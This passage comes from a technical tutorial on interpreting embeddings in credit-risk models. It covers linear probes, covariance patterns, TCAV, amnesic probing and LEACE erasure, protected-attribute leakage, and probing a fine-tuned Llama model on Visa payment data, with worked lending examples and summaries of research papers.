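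A lender can easily create the same problem by taking its student labels from one university's banking app and its non-students from everywhere else. The probe may then detect users of the app instead of students. A change of market can cause a similar failure even if the labels are good. In the earlier example, students had less regular salaries than other customers, and the probe had a ROC-AUC of 0.86. Suppose that in another country students receive a monthly grant, which the encoder counts as salary, making their income half a standard deviation more regular than other customers'. With the same encoder, the probe would have a ROC-AUC of 0.36, worse than chance, because it measures irregular income.

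To catch such failures, the analyst can leave an entire market or period out of the probe's training data and test on it afterwards. CARTA provides a partial example. When the researchers trained the linear model on the earliest 70% of IEEE-CIS transactions and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.240 with the embedding and 0.180 with the raw inputs. A random split in the same run gave 0.198 and 0.134, so the embedding still had an advantage when the test transactions came from a later period. However, the encoder's own training data included those later transactions, without their fraud labels. The researchers also have not tested CARTA on merchants absent from the training data.

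If the probe fails in a new market, the analyst can refit it on labelled customers from that market. If the refitted probe works, the embedding still contains the feature, but a different direction now predicts it. If the refitted probe fails despite having enough data, the feature isn't linearly decodable in that market, and the analyst should stop using it to describe embeddings there.

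## Finding the direction of a known feature and measuring what known features leave out

A probe that passes these checks shows that a feature can be decoded from the embeddings, but not how the embeddings change when the feature changes, or whether the score rises or falls with it. To find that out, an analyst needs a direction in the embedding space that represents the feature. The probe's weights may not give this direction, because training picks them to predict the feature as accurately as possible, and they can point well away from where customers with the feature are.

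### Probe weights, mean differences and covariance patterns

A linear probe predicts a known feature f from the weighted sum w·z, so one candidate direction is the weight vector w. For a yes/no feature, the analyst can instead subtract the group means:

d = (average embedding with the feature) − (average embedding without it)

For a numerical feature, the counterpart is the covariance pattern:

a = Cov(z, f) / Var(f)

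Each entry of *a* estimates how much one coordinate rises, on average, when *f* rises by one unit. If *f* is 1 for students and 0 for everyone else, *a* and *d* are identical.

In the lending example, with independent inputs, the probe weights and the covariance pattern for salary regularity are both (−0.6, 0.8). Now suppose that overdrafts and salary regularity have a correlation of −0.6. The probe stays the same, because −0.6z1 + 0.8z2 still recovers salary regularity exactly. But a customer whose salary regularity is one unit higher now has 0.6 units fewer overdrafts on average, so the pattern becomes

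a = (−0.6, 0.8) − 0.6 × (0.8, 0.6) = (−1.08, 0.44)

The score's own weights are (2, 1), and the two directions relate to them very differently:

| Direction for salary regularity | Vector | Cosine with the score's weights | Change in score per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe weights | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.18 | −0.40 |
| Covariance pattern | (−1.08, 0.44) | −0.66 | −1.72 |

Salary regularity looks almost irrelevant to risk in one row and strongly related to it in the other. −0.40 is the effect on the score of a one-unit increase in salary regularity when overdrafts stay the same. −1.72 is the average difference in score between customers whose salary regularity differs by one unit, of which −1.32 comes from differences in their overdrafts. A lender that used −1.72 to tell an applicant how much her irregular salary mattered would mostly be describing the effect of her overdrafts.

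Probe weights give the effect with overdrafts held fixed only because this encoder is a rotation. In general, they show how to read a feature from the embedding, not how the embedding moves when the feature changes. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference using two brain sensors. One records a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the other records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second reading from the first, so the weights are (1, −1). The heartbeat sensor records none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the other sensor's, whereas the covariance pattern gives it zero.

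The same effect can reverse a conclusion about lending. Suppose, as before, that students' salaries are 1.5 units less regular than other customers' and their overdrafts are average, but that the two inputs have a correlation of −0.6 within each group. Students' scores are then 0.6 higher on average, and the mean difference, (0.9, −1.2), gives exactly that increase. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (0.12, −1.16), which amounts to −0.6x1 − x2. It gives higher values to people whose salaries are less regular than their overdrafts would suggest. Moving along those weights reduces overdrafts as well as salary regularity and lowers the score by 0.92, so somebody who used them would wrongly conclude that being a student reduces the risk score.

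Haufe and colleagues tested how well covariance patterns and logistic regression weights recover a known pattern, using 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distracting signal 60%, and noise the rest. Covariance patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99 with the true pattern, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the weights of three logistic regressions. The misleading weights were also stable across datasets, so they would have passed a significance test. Regularisation only partly corrected them.

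Haufe and colleagues compute the pattern from the probe's output instead of the feature itself, so they can convert any linear probe into a pattern. The two versions point the same way for ordinary least squares, but a poor probe can distort the version based on its output. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*, a brain-imaging study, reports only the absolute size of its patterns because labelling, regularisation and correlations can all affect the sign. The sign is what a lender most wants to know, so it is better to keep the labelling fixed and check that the sign stays the same under resampling.

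### Measuring how a score changes along a direction

The best-known way to relate such a direction to a model's output comes from image recognition. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, start with a set of pictures that illustrate a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. They train a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets using a network's internal vectors. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector v. The sensitivity of a score h to the concept is then

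S(z) = ∇h(z) · v

which is the rate at which the score changes as z moves along v. To summarise a whole class, such as zebras, they report the share of its pictures for which S is positive. This share is called the TCAV score (for "testing with concept activation vectors").

The TCAV score does not measure the size of the effect. With a linear scoring head, S is the same for every customer, so the score can only be 0 or 1, and a negligible effect gets the same score as a large one. A lender should therefore also report the average of S. If the head uses boosted trees, which have no useful gradients, the analyst has to move the embedding a finite distance and rerun the head.

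A random set of pictures also produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the training with different random pictures, typically 500 times. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. This test filters out meaningless concepts, but it can't detect a direction that is consistently wrong. In the student example, nearly every run with enough customers would produce a negative sensitivity, even though students have higher scores.

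The coordinate system can also change the answer. Suppose the inputs are independent again and the encoder records z2 in units twice as large, so that every value is halved. To keep all outputs the same, the head's weights become (2, 2) and the probe's weights for salary regularity become (−0.6, 1.6). Their product changes sign, from −0.4 to +2.0, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. The covariance pattern becomes (−0.6, 0.4), and its product with the head's weights is still −0.4. The pattern describes a movement of the embedding, so it rescales as the embedding does, and the resulting change in score stays the same.

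Cosines don't have this stability, even for patterns. In the correlated example, replacing z1 with 2z1 + z2 changes the pattern's cosine from −0.66 to −0.97, while the change in score per step remains −1.72, so it makes sense to report the change in score per unit of the feature rather than the cosine.

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared classifier weights with covariance patterns on images where they could add or remove a concept. They defined the true direction as the difference between a network's vectors for the same image with and without the concept. On skin lesions with an added timestamp, hand X-rays with altered brightness, and artificial birds, the patterns were closer to the true direction than the weights were at every layer of the network they examined. As expected, the weights were better at separating images with the concept from those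 without it.

The birds also provided a test of concept sensitivity, because each class of bird had one defining part, such as its beak, and the other parts were random. A network had to use the defining part, so that part's TCAV score should have been far from 0.5. Patterns gave the largest possible distance from 0.5 for all three networks tested, while classifier weights did so for only one. This test is easy for patterns because the other parts were random, whereas a lender's features are correlated with one another. As the salary example shows, a pattern includes whatever tends to come with the feature.

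Pahde and colleagues recommend classifier weights for deciding whether a concept is present, and patterns for measuring sensitivity or altering a model. For some features, a lender can also adapt their method of pairing images, for example by adding three overdrafts to a real customer's history and rerunning the encoder. The resulting change in the embedding gives the feature's direction for that customer without relying on correlations, provided the edited history is realistic. This method isn't possible for a feature like occupation, which has no single set of events to add or remove.

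Kim and colleagues suggest two further checks that also work well for customers. The first sorts new examples by how closely they align with the vector. When they sorted pictures of neckties by a vector for "model women", the top three all showed women, which revealed what the vector had captured. An analyst could read the histories of the customers furthest along the student direction and see whether they have tuition payments or merely live in the same town. The second check replaces the random examples with a closely related group. Comparing students with other customers under 25 should remove much of what young people have in common from the student direction.

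### Predicting the embedding from known features

Directions describe features one at a time. To find out how much of the embedding a whole list of known features accounts for, the analyst can reverse the probe's regression and predict the embedding from the features:

ẑ = c + b₁f₁ + b₂f₂ + … + b_k f_k

Here c and each b are vectors with one entry per coordinate. With only one feature, b₁ is its covariance pattern. With several, each b describes how the embedding changes with one feature while the other listed features stay fixed. In the correlated example, adding overdrafts to the regression returns the vector for salary regularity to (−0.6, 0.8) and its effect on the score to −0.4. A feature's b is usually the best direction for a lender's purposes, although the regression can't adjust for unlisted features.

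The analyst fits the regression on some customers and measures the variance explained on others:

R² = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

where z̄ is the average embedding. Testing on other customers matters because adding irrelevant features always improves the fit to the original ones. The same calculation for the score, using s in place of z, shows how much of the score the features explain. In the lending example with independent inputs, the results are:

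| Known feature | Share of embedding variance | Share after replacing z1 with 2z1 + z2 | Share of score variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overdrafts | 50% | 87% | 97% |
| Salary regularity | 50% | 13% | 3% |

Overdrafts account for 64% of the variance of z1 and 36% of the variance of z2, an average of 50%. The score is 2.2x1 − 0.4x2, so overdrafts account for 4.84 of its variance of 5.0, or about 97%. An analyst should report both the embedding's share and the score's share, because a reader given only one could wrongly assume it applies to the other.

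The share of the embedding depends on scale because coordinates with a large variance dominate the total. Standardising each coordinate removes this effect, but the share still depends on the choice of axes. Whitening removes both effects by transforming the embedding so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. The share is then the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, and is 50% in the example.

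One drawback of whitening is that it gives a barely varying coordinate, which may be mostly noise, as much weight as any other. It also limits how much the known features can explain, since k features in a linear regression can explain at most k of the m equally weighted dimensions. Five known features could explain at most 2.6% of a whitened 192-number embedding, however important they were. The share of the score has no such limit and doesn't depend on the embedding's coordinates.

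If features are correlated, the shares of variance they each explain overlap and can't be summed. Overdrafts and salary regularity, with a correlation of −0.6, each explain 68% of the embedding's variance, for a total of 136%. Reporting how much each feature adds to a regression that already includes the others avoids this double counting. Salary regularity adds 32 percentage points to the 68% that overdrafts explain.

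### What an unexplained remainder means

The unexplained part of an embedding may be something new that the encoder learned, but it may also have a more ordinary source. It could reflect a familiar feature that nobody computed, or details with no lasting meaning, such as how a bank abbreviates a merchant's name.

The listed features may also affect the embedding in ways that a linear regression can't capture. Suppose the encoder has a third coordinate equal to x1·x2, and that both inputs are independent and normally distributed. A linear regression on x1 and x2 then explains none of the third coordinate and only two thirds of the whole embedding, although the two features determine it completely. The analyst should add products and squares of the features, or use a more flexible model such as boosted trees, before calling the remainder unknown.

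The size of the remainder is also a poor guide to its importance to the score. If an encoder output 10x1 and x2, overdrafts (x1) would explain 99% of the embedding's variance, but they would explain none of the score from a head that used only the second coordinate.

If the head is linear, applying it to ẑ and to z − ẑ splits the score into an explained part and a remainder. With overdrafts as the only known feature, the applicant's score of 3.5 splits into an explained 3.3 and a remainder of 0.2. Another customer with average overdrafts and a salary regularity of −3 would score 1.2, all of it from the remainder, even though overdrafts explain 97% of the variance across customers. As with a surrogate, the lender should therefore check the remainder for each applicant and look for another explanation when it is large.

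The analyst can also fit a new head to the remainder alone and test whether it predicts default among new customers. Success would show that the regression left out useful information, while failure would be weaker evidence that it left out nothing useful, as with a failed probe.

### Tracing a probe back to what produces it

An analyst can see what a probe responds to by attributing its output to the encoder's inputs, as with any other direction. For the applicant, the student probe, −0.6x1 − x2, outputs −0.4, the sum of −0.9 from overdrafts and +0.5 from salary regularity. The large contribution from overdrafts shows that the probe relies on a feature in which students don't differ from other people. With a real encoder, an attribution concentrated on merchants in university towns would suggest that the probe identifies places more than students.

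In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) applied this idea inside language models and called it Concept-Targeted Attribution. They studied toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning (whether a question needs several steps or simple recall) in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. For each concept, they computed a mean-difference direction from up to 5,000 examples per class. They chose mean differences over logistic regression weights because earlier work had found mean differences to be more closely connected to model outputs.

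To trace the probe's output, they replaced part of each layer's computation with a transcoder, a model that approximates it using a small number of active features. They then followed the contributions of those features to the probe's output, and separately to the model's choice of next word fragment. Finally, they removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. The results for Gemma were:

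| Concept | Probe output before | Change after removing probe-only features | Next fragment changed | Change after removing output-only features | Next fragment changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | −61.2 | 0% | −0.7 | 100% |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −40.4 | 0% | +0.4 | 100% |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | +5.1 | 0% | +0.5 | 92% |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | −12.0 | 25% | −0.03 | 100% |

This is good evidence that tracing finds features that matter to the probe. Removing these features raised the reasoning output because that output started below zero, on the wrong side for the concept. The evidence is weaker for Palit and colleagues' conclusion that "knowing and saying" rely on separate mechanisms. They selected each set of features for its influence on one result and not the other, so some separation was inevitable. Many features also appeared in both traces, and removing these lowered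 the toxicity output by 66.0 and changed the next fragment in 38% of cases. For truthfulness, the figures were 38.9 and 67%.

The most useful findings for explanation are about what the probes responded to. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on pairs of toxic and polite sentences with the same meaning, hoping to isolate harmful intent. The trace led mainly to two features in the first layer, which respond to insults about intelligence and to swear words. The most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 traces and was equally active for positive and negative reviews, so it probably detects film reviews in general. One feature for reasoning responded to the form of a question, such as "formal or casual". Nobody could have learned what the sentiment and reasoning probes responded to from their accuracy, which was 80% and 88%.

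However, those accuracies aren't strictly for the directions that Palit and colleagues traced. They traced plain mean differences but measured accuracy after correcting for the covariance within each class, which brings a mean difference much closer to probe weights. As the student example shows, a mean difference and probe weights can point in very different directions, so an analyst should report accuracy for the same direction that the attribution explains.

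Palit and colleagues also used 35 properties of the traces, such as how concentrated the contributions were, to predict a probe's accuracy at each layer. For Gemma, the rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy was 0.91, and the predictions explained 84% of the variance. The test could be too easy, because the training data included neighbouring layers of the same concept, whose traces overlap heavily. On concepts left out of training entirely, the correlation was still 0.93 to 0.95 for sentiment and reasoning in Gemma. But it ranged from −0.74 to 0.48 in Llama, so traces can't yet replace testing a probe on labelled data.

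Analysts can also attribute a probe's output to the embedding's coordinates instead of its inputs. Rautenberg, Kuhlmann and colleagues did this for a 64-number embedding of a speaker's voice in *On Feature Importance and Interpretability of Speaker Representations* (2023). Their encoder had learned to separate slowly changing parts of the speech signal from fast-changing ones, without being told who was speaking. They trained and tested several kinds of probe on recordings of 300 German speakers, with different speakers in each set. The best probe explained 97% of the variance in average pitch, 85% in a measure of how energy is divided between low and high frequencies, and 42% in the average length of voiced segments.

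Hoarseness and nasality were much harder to predict. The best F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 56% for hoarseness and 63% for nasality, hardly better than guessing. An earlier study of the same recordings reached 87% for hoarseness with six hand-picked acoustic measures, so the recordings contained the information. Averaging over the whole recording may have removed it from the embedding or made it hard to extract.

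Rautenberg and colleagues then used Shapley values to divide the predictions of pitch and frequency balance among the 64 coordinates. The contributions were spread widely, and no coordinate was dedicated to either property. They conclude that altering one property without affecting others would be difficult. That doesn't follow from the spread, because the spread depends on the coordinate system, and they had used a linear probe to find a single direction that explained 95% of the variance in pitch. In the lending example, overdrafts and salary regularity are both spread over z1 and z2, but moving the embedding along (−0.6, 0.8) changes salary regularity without changing overdrafts.

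## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can recover a feature perfectly from an embedding even if the feature has no effect on the score. In the lending example, where s = 2z1 + z2, suppose the lender has an index of freelance work equal to −0.4x1 − 2.2x2. The probe z1 − 2z2 reproduces this index exactly. Moving the applicant's embedding one step along (1, −2), from (1.5, 0.5) to (2.5, −1.5), raises the probe's output from 0.5 to 5.5 but leaves her score at 3.5.

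The score does depend on both inputs that make up the index. A step along (1, −2) corresponds to 0.4 units fewer overdrafts, which lowers the score by 0.88, and a salary 2.2 units less regular, which raises it by the same amount. Whether a model uses a feature therefore depends on what else changes with it, so a test has to specify those other changes.

### Changing the feature and rerunning the model

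The most direct test is to change the feature in the input and rerun the whole model. Raising the applicant's salary regularity from −0.5 to the average lowers her score from 3.5 to 3.3. For a real customer, an analyst might shift the dates of some salary credits and recompute any ordinary columns that depend on them. This test doesn't use a probe, so a probe's mistakes can't affect the result.

Alternatively, the analyst can move the embedding along the feature's direction without changing the history. The direction for salary regularity is (−0.6, 0.8), and half a step along it takes the applicant's embedding to (1.2, 0.9) and her score to 3.3 again. The test takes little compute because only the head has to run again, and it works for features such as occupation that the analyst can't edit into a history. However, the direction may be wrong, and a long step can produce an embedding unlike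 any real customer's. The analyst can reduce these risks by keeping steps within the range that real customers cover and using other probes to check that the remaining features have not changed.

A third test is to erase the feature from every customer's embedding and run the same head on the results. Erasing salary regularity also takes the applicant's score to 3.3. The three tests give the same result here because the encoder is linear and the inputs are independent. Refitting the head after the erasure would instead test whether a model could work without the feature, because the new head may use substitutes for it.

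Almost any change to an embedding changes the score a little, so each result should be compared with random changes of the same size. A step of length 0.5 in a random direction, as long as the half step above, changes the score by 0.71 on average, and 89% of random directions change it by more than 0.2. So the score does depend on salary regularity, but less than on a typical direction. In a real embedding, some coordinates vary much more than others, so it makes sense to whiten the embedding before drawing random directions. Otherwise, many of them will be directions in which customers hardly differ.

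The analyst should compare erasure with removing the same number of random directions, and compare editing a history with editing the same number of randomly chosen events. The analyst should also report the average absolute change in the score, because increases for some customers can cancel decreases for others.

### Amnesic probing

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. The study erased one grammatical feature at a time from BERT's final embeddings and measured how often BERT still predicted the right word.

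The erasure method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), trains a linear probe and removes the directions it relies on. It repeats this on what is left until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label. The control experiment removes an equal number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

| Feature | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, feature erased |
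|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Word class, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Word class, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Probes found phrase boundaries about 25 percentage points more accurately than guessing, but erasing the boundaries didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Erasing coarse word classes lowered prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing random directions lowered it by less than 5, so BERT seems to use word classes. The evidence that it uses grammatical roles is much weaker than it looks, because erasing them meant removing 738 of the embeddings' 768 directions, and removing that many at random also ruined the predictions.

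Elazar and colleagues found almost no rank correlation between a feature's probe accuracy and the damage from erasing it. They tested only six features, too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the feature. Whether a model uses a feature can also depend on the task. When BERT had to guess hidden words, erasing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for random removal.

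INLP may also remove features that only correlate with the target. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the erased feature back to the model as a separate input and retrained the final layer. Accuracy returned to at least its original level for every feature except grammatical role and fine word class, and fine word class fell only slightly short. They take a full recovery as evidence that losing the feature itself was enough to explain the drop in accuracy.

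### Erasing a feature with LEACE

A less destructive method is LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) introduced in *LEACE*. It uses a formula instead of a series of probes:

r(z) = z − W⁺PW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average embedding, W whitens the embedding, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. P projects onto the whitened covariance between the embedding and the feature, so the formula subtracts the part of the embedding responsible for that covariance. For a single feature f, it simplifies to

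r(z) = z − a(f̂ − f̄)/R²

where a is the feature's covariance pattern from the previous section, f̂ is the prediction of an ordinary linear regression probe, f̄ is the feature's average, and R² is the share of the feature's variance that the probe explains. LEACE thus uses the probe to decide how far to move each embedding, but moves it along the pattern, not along the probe's weights.

Belrose and colleagues prove that three conditions are equivalent for a categorical feature: every category has the same average embedding, the embedding has zero covariance with the feature, and no linear predictor does better than a constant guess. Among erasures that use a linear transformation plus a constant, LEACE meets these conditions with the smallest average squared change to the embeddings. For a numerical feature such as salary regularity, the guarantee covers linear regression with squared error.

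LEACE's guarantee doesn't cover nonlinear predictors. Suppose freelancers and employees have the same average embedding, but freelancers' embeddings are more spread out. LEACE would change nothing, and boosted trees could still identify many freelancers by their extreme values. So if a nonlinear scoring head gives the same score after LEACE, it may still use the feature.

The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an optimally fitted linear probe must score a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on that data, so the score is not evidence about new records. An analyst should test the erasure on customers who weren't in that data, with both linear and nonlinear probes.

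Belrose and colleagues repeated the amnesic experiment on BERT, erasing word classes from one layer at a time. LEACE removed 17 dimensions and INLP removed 360, even though INLP stopped before it had erased the feature completely. Erasure did the most damage at layer 6 with INLP but at layer 11 with LEACE, so the choice of method also changed the conclusion.

They also erased word classes from every layer of larger language models. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An earlier method that ignores correlations between coordinates raised the loss to 3.24. An analyst using only that method would have greatly overestimated how much the model relies on word classes.

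### Erasing a feature that is correlated with others

LEACE becomes harder to interpret when features are correlated. Suppose again that overdrafts and salary regularity have a correlation of −0.6. The covariance pattern for salary regularity is then (−1.08, 0.44). The probe still predicts it perfectly, so R² is 1, and the applicant's prediction is −0.5. LEACE gives

r(z) = (1.5, 0.5) + 0.5 × (−1.08, 0.44) = (0.96, 0.72)

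and the score falls from 3.5 to 2.64. The new embedding is the one that a customer with 1.2 units of overdrafts and an average salary regularity would have. LEACE has also removed 0.3 units of overdrafts, the amount that goes with her irregular salary on average.

| Change to the embedding | Overdrafts | Salary regularity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Set salary regularity to average, keep overdrafts | 1.5 | 0 | 3.3 |
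| LEACE | 1.2 | 0 | 2.64 |
| INLP | 0 | 0 | 0 |

INLP with linear regression as its probe would delete the whole embedding. The first round removes salary regularity and leaves overdrafts, but overdrafts still predict salary regularity, so the second round removes them too.

Erasing a feature can change the score even when the head doesn't use that feature. If the head computed s = x1, LEACE would still lower the applicant's score from 1.5 to 1.2. Giving the feature back, as Elazar and colleagues did, wouldn't reveal the problem, because a new head could combine the erased embedding with salary regularity and reproduce the old scores exactly, whether or not the old head had used that feature.

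The lender should therefore report both figures and what each one holds fixed. Setting salary regularity to the average while keeping overdrafts the same lowers the applicant's score by 0.2. Removing everything in the embedding that linearly predicts salary regularity lowers it by 0.86, of which 0.66 comes from overdrafts. If the analyst can't separate the two parts, they should state that the erasure may also have removed information about other features, and list the known features whose probes got worse afterward.

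LEACE also leaves more information behind than the zero correlation suggests. In the correlated example, the erased embedding contains one number, x1 + 0.6x2, where x1 is the overdraft count and x2 is salary regularity. Across all customers, this number has no correlation with salary regularity. But if the head also receives the overdraft count as an ordinary column, it can subtract x1 and recover salary regularity exactly.

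He and colleagues prove a general version of this for a yes/no task and a yes/no sensitive attribute. If the two are associated, an embedding that keeps any linear signal about the task can't hide the attribute from linear predictors across the whole population and within each task group at the same time. Their experiments used images, not financial data. On 85 pairs of facial attributes, attributes remained readable within task groups after LEACE for all four encoders tested. On chest X-rays, the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. A probe on all the erased embeddings did worse at detecting the tube than guessing from the diagnosis, but the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

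TC-LEACE instead equalises the averages within each task group. It recovered most of the accuracy lost to LEACE on the medical task. A lender using it would erase an attribute separately among defaulters and non-defaulters, but a customer's predicted risk might still reveal something about the attribute.

### Protected characteristics

Fair-lending law gives lenders a reason to leave gender and race out of their models, but other inputs can still reveal them. Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026), in *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, tested this on 30,000 records from a public dataset of credit-card defaults in Taiwan. They removed gender and trained logistic regression and boosted trees to predict it from the remaining inputs. The best ROC-AUC was 0.65. The higher values came from models that included age and marital status, and purely financial inputs predicted gender less well.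 Among the financial inputs, the credit limit and recent bill amounts contributed the most.

Navya and colleagues conclude that a credit model learns to discriminate through such proxies. They show that gender is moderately predictable from the inputs, but they didn't test whether changing or erasing gender information alters the credit model's predictions. Age and marital status received different attributions for men and women, but this could happen because the two groups differ in age and marital status, without the model inferring anyone's gender. The models also passed the usual fairness checks, such as comparing how often men and women receive each prediction. The study used raw columns, so it doesn't show how much gender information a transaction embedding would contain.

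Outside finance, *Identity by Design, Demographics by Accident* (Khan, Nilackshan and colleagues, 2026) tried to suppress gender in embeddings that identify people by their voice, gaze, typing or walk. The paper tested 11 models on nine datasets with four methods. It measured any loss of recognition accuracy by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the system accepts impostors as often as it rejects genuine users.

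| Embedding and method | Gender accuracy | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Voice (ECAPA-TDNN), adversarial | 86.1% → 52.1% | 0.90% → 0.97% |
| Voice (WavLM), adversarial | 94.8% → 57.0% | 4.64% → 4.84% |
| Touch typing, adversarial | 62.0% → 50.0% | 15.4% → 16.2% |
| Touch typing with motion sensors, variable elimination | 63.5% → 55.4% | 12.2% → 44.7% |

The adversarial method rebuilds the embedding so that a classifier can't find gender in it, and variable elimination removes the parts that best predict gender. Khan and colleagues conclude that success depends on how separable gender is from identity, not on how much gender information the embedding contains at first. The voice results support this, since gender was easy to detect and could be removed with little loss of identity information. Khan and colleagues also describe typing embeddings as resistant to all four methods, but the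 third row of the table is a clear exception.

Some suppression methods made gender easier to predict. On one gaze dataset of 96 people, prediction accuracy rose from 56.9% to 79.2%, although part of that rise could be chance with so few people. A lender would have to probe its own embeddings again after suppression to check whether it had worked. A higher error rate after suppression doesn't prove that the original system used gender, because these methods can also remove other information, and the study didn't compare them with random removal.

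Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*, tested how erasure changes a medical model's errors. They trained diagnostic heads on frozen embeddings of chest X-rays from 15,000 patients, used LEACE to erase age, sex and race together, and then trained new heads. The original heads missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group. With neural heads, erasure reduced this gap in miss rates from 0.167 to 0.054 for one encoder (BiomedCLIP) and from 0.136 to 0.101 for another (RAD-DINO). Diagnostic ROC-AUC fell by only about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively.

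This suggests that information linked to age contributed to the gap. But erasing three characteristics at once makes it hard to attribute the effect to age alone, and LEACE may also have removed medical features that correlate with age. Patients aged 80 and over did not benefit. BiomedCLIP's gap for them went from −0.027 to +0.035, which means the model had missed illness slightly less often in these patients than in the largest group, and now missed it slightly more often.

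Askari and Golnari also measured patient-level leakage, which is how well an attacker could tell whether a patient's records were in the head's training data. Erasure left it almost unchanged. The attacker's ROC-AUC went from 0.698 to 0.700 for BiomedCLIP and from 0.907 to 0.913 for RAD-DINO. Training for 5 passes over the data instead of 30 reduced RAD-DINO's leakage to 0.694 without lowering its diagnostic performance. So erasing demographics can make errors more equal without reducing leakage.

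The study also shows the limits of LEACE's linear guarantee. After erasure, a neural probe could still identify sex from RAD-DINO's embeddings with a ROC-AUC of 0.994, down from 0.998. Even a linear probe scored 0.683. Askari and Golnari suggest this is because they fitted LEACE to individual X-rays but trained the probes on each patient's average embedding. A lender could have the same problem if it fitted an erasure to monthly embeddings and then scored customers on their annual averages.

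### Interventions on a model of payment records

In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) combined interventions with probes on a financial model at Visa. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B, a small pretrained language model, on billions of labelled payment records. They wrote each record's hundreds of features as 600 to 1,300 tokens of text and trained the model to predict a final label of 0 or 1. Visa doesn't disclose what a positive label means, but says positives are extremely rare.

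On later records, the model detected 38.3% of positives at the false-positive rate Visa uses, compared with 37.5% for Visa's production model. Averaging the two models' scores raised the detection rate to 45.9%, so the models had learned partly different patterns from the same features.

To find out what the model uses, Dou and colleagues replaced either an internal product code or the payment amount's range, or bucket, in a record. They left the rest of the text unchanged and compared the predictions. The last column gives the average probabilities as log-odds, the scale on which a fixed contribution from one field would add the same amount to every prediction.

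| Swap | True label | Average predicted probability | Change in log-odds (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with 0.24% positives → code with 33% | Positive | 0.412 → 0.837 | +2.0 |
| | Negative | 0.036 → 0.240 | +2.1 |
| Code with 33% positives → code with none | Positive | 0.753 → 0.191 | −2.6 |
| | Negative | 0.167 → 0.012 | −2.8 |
| Lowest amount → highest | Positive | 0.764 → 0.863 | +0.7 |
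| | Negative | 0.157 → 0.606 | +2.1 |
| Highest amount → lowest | Positive | 0.674 → 0.533 | −0.6 |
| | Negative | 0.170 → 0.126 | −0.4 |

The percentages are shares of the training sample, in which Visa had reduced the number of negatives. Dou and colleagues conclude that the model treats product codes like a lookup table, adding a fixed amount that depends on how often each code was positive in training. Each code swap changed the log-odds by nearly the same amount for positives and negatives, which supports this conclusion.

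The lowest and highest amounts had almost the same share of positives in training, about 32%, so a lookup table can't explain the effect of the amount. Dou and colleagues argue that the model treats larger amounts as riskier. The direction of every change fits that account, but the sizes vary too much for a simple rule. Raising the amount added 2.1 to the log-odds of negatives, while lowering it subtracted only 0.4. One possible reason is that writing the highest amount into the record of a small purchase creates a combination that wasn't in the training data. Dou and colleagues warn about such combinations and say that the swaps don't show what would happen if the transaction itself changed.

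To test the model's internal parts, they then trained a linear probe on the vectors after each layer to predict the transaction's label, using 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative records. In the unmodified model, the probe's accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer. They then replaced the output of one part at a time with its average value. They did this for all 512 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and all 16 feed-forward blocks, which process each token's vector separately. Replacing the output of either of the first two feed-forward blocks made the probe's accuracy level off within two or three layers. No other single part had a comparable effect.

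Dou and colleagues conclude that the first two blocks are necessary for the signal that identifies positives. But disabling a block this early may damage everything later layers compute, so the result doesn't show that these blocks specialise in recognising positives. The result also doesn't show that individual attention heads are unimportant, because the other 31 heads in a layer may compensate for a missing one.

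The probe also predicts the business label rather than a known feature. To test whether the model uses a feature such as merchant type, an analyst could train a probe for that feature on the same internal vectors and then erase the feature from them. The analyst would then compare the change in the model's own score with the change caused by a random erasure.

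## Finding and naming features without labels

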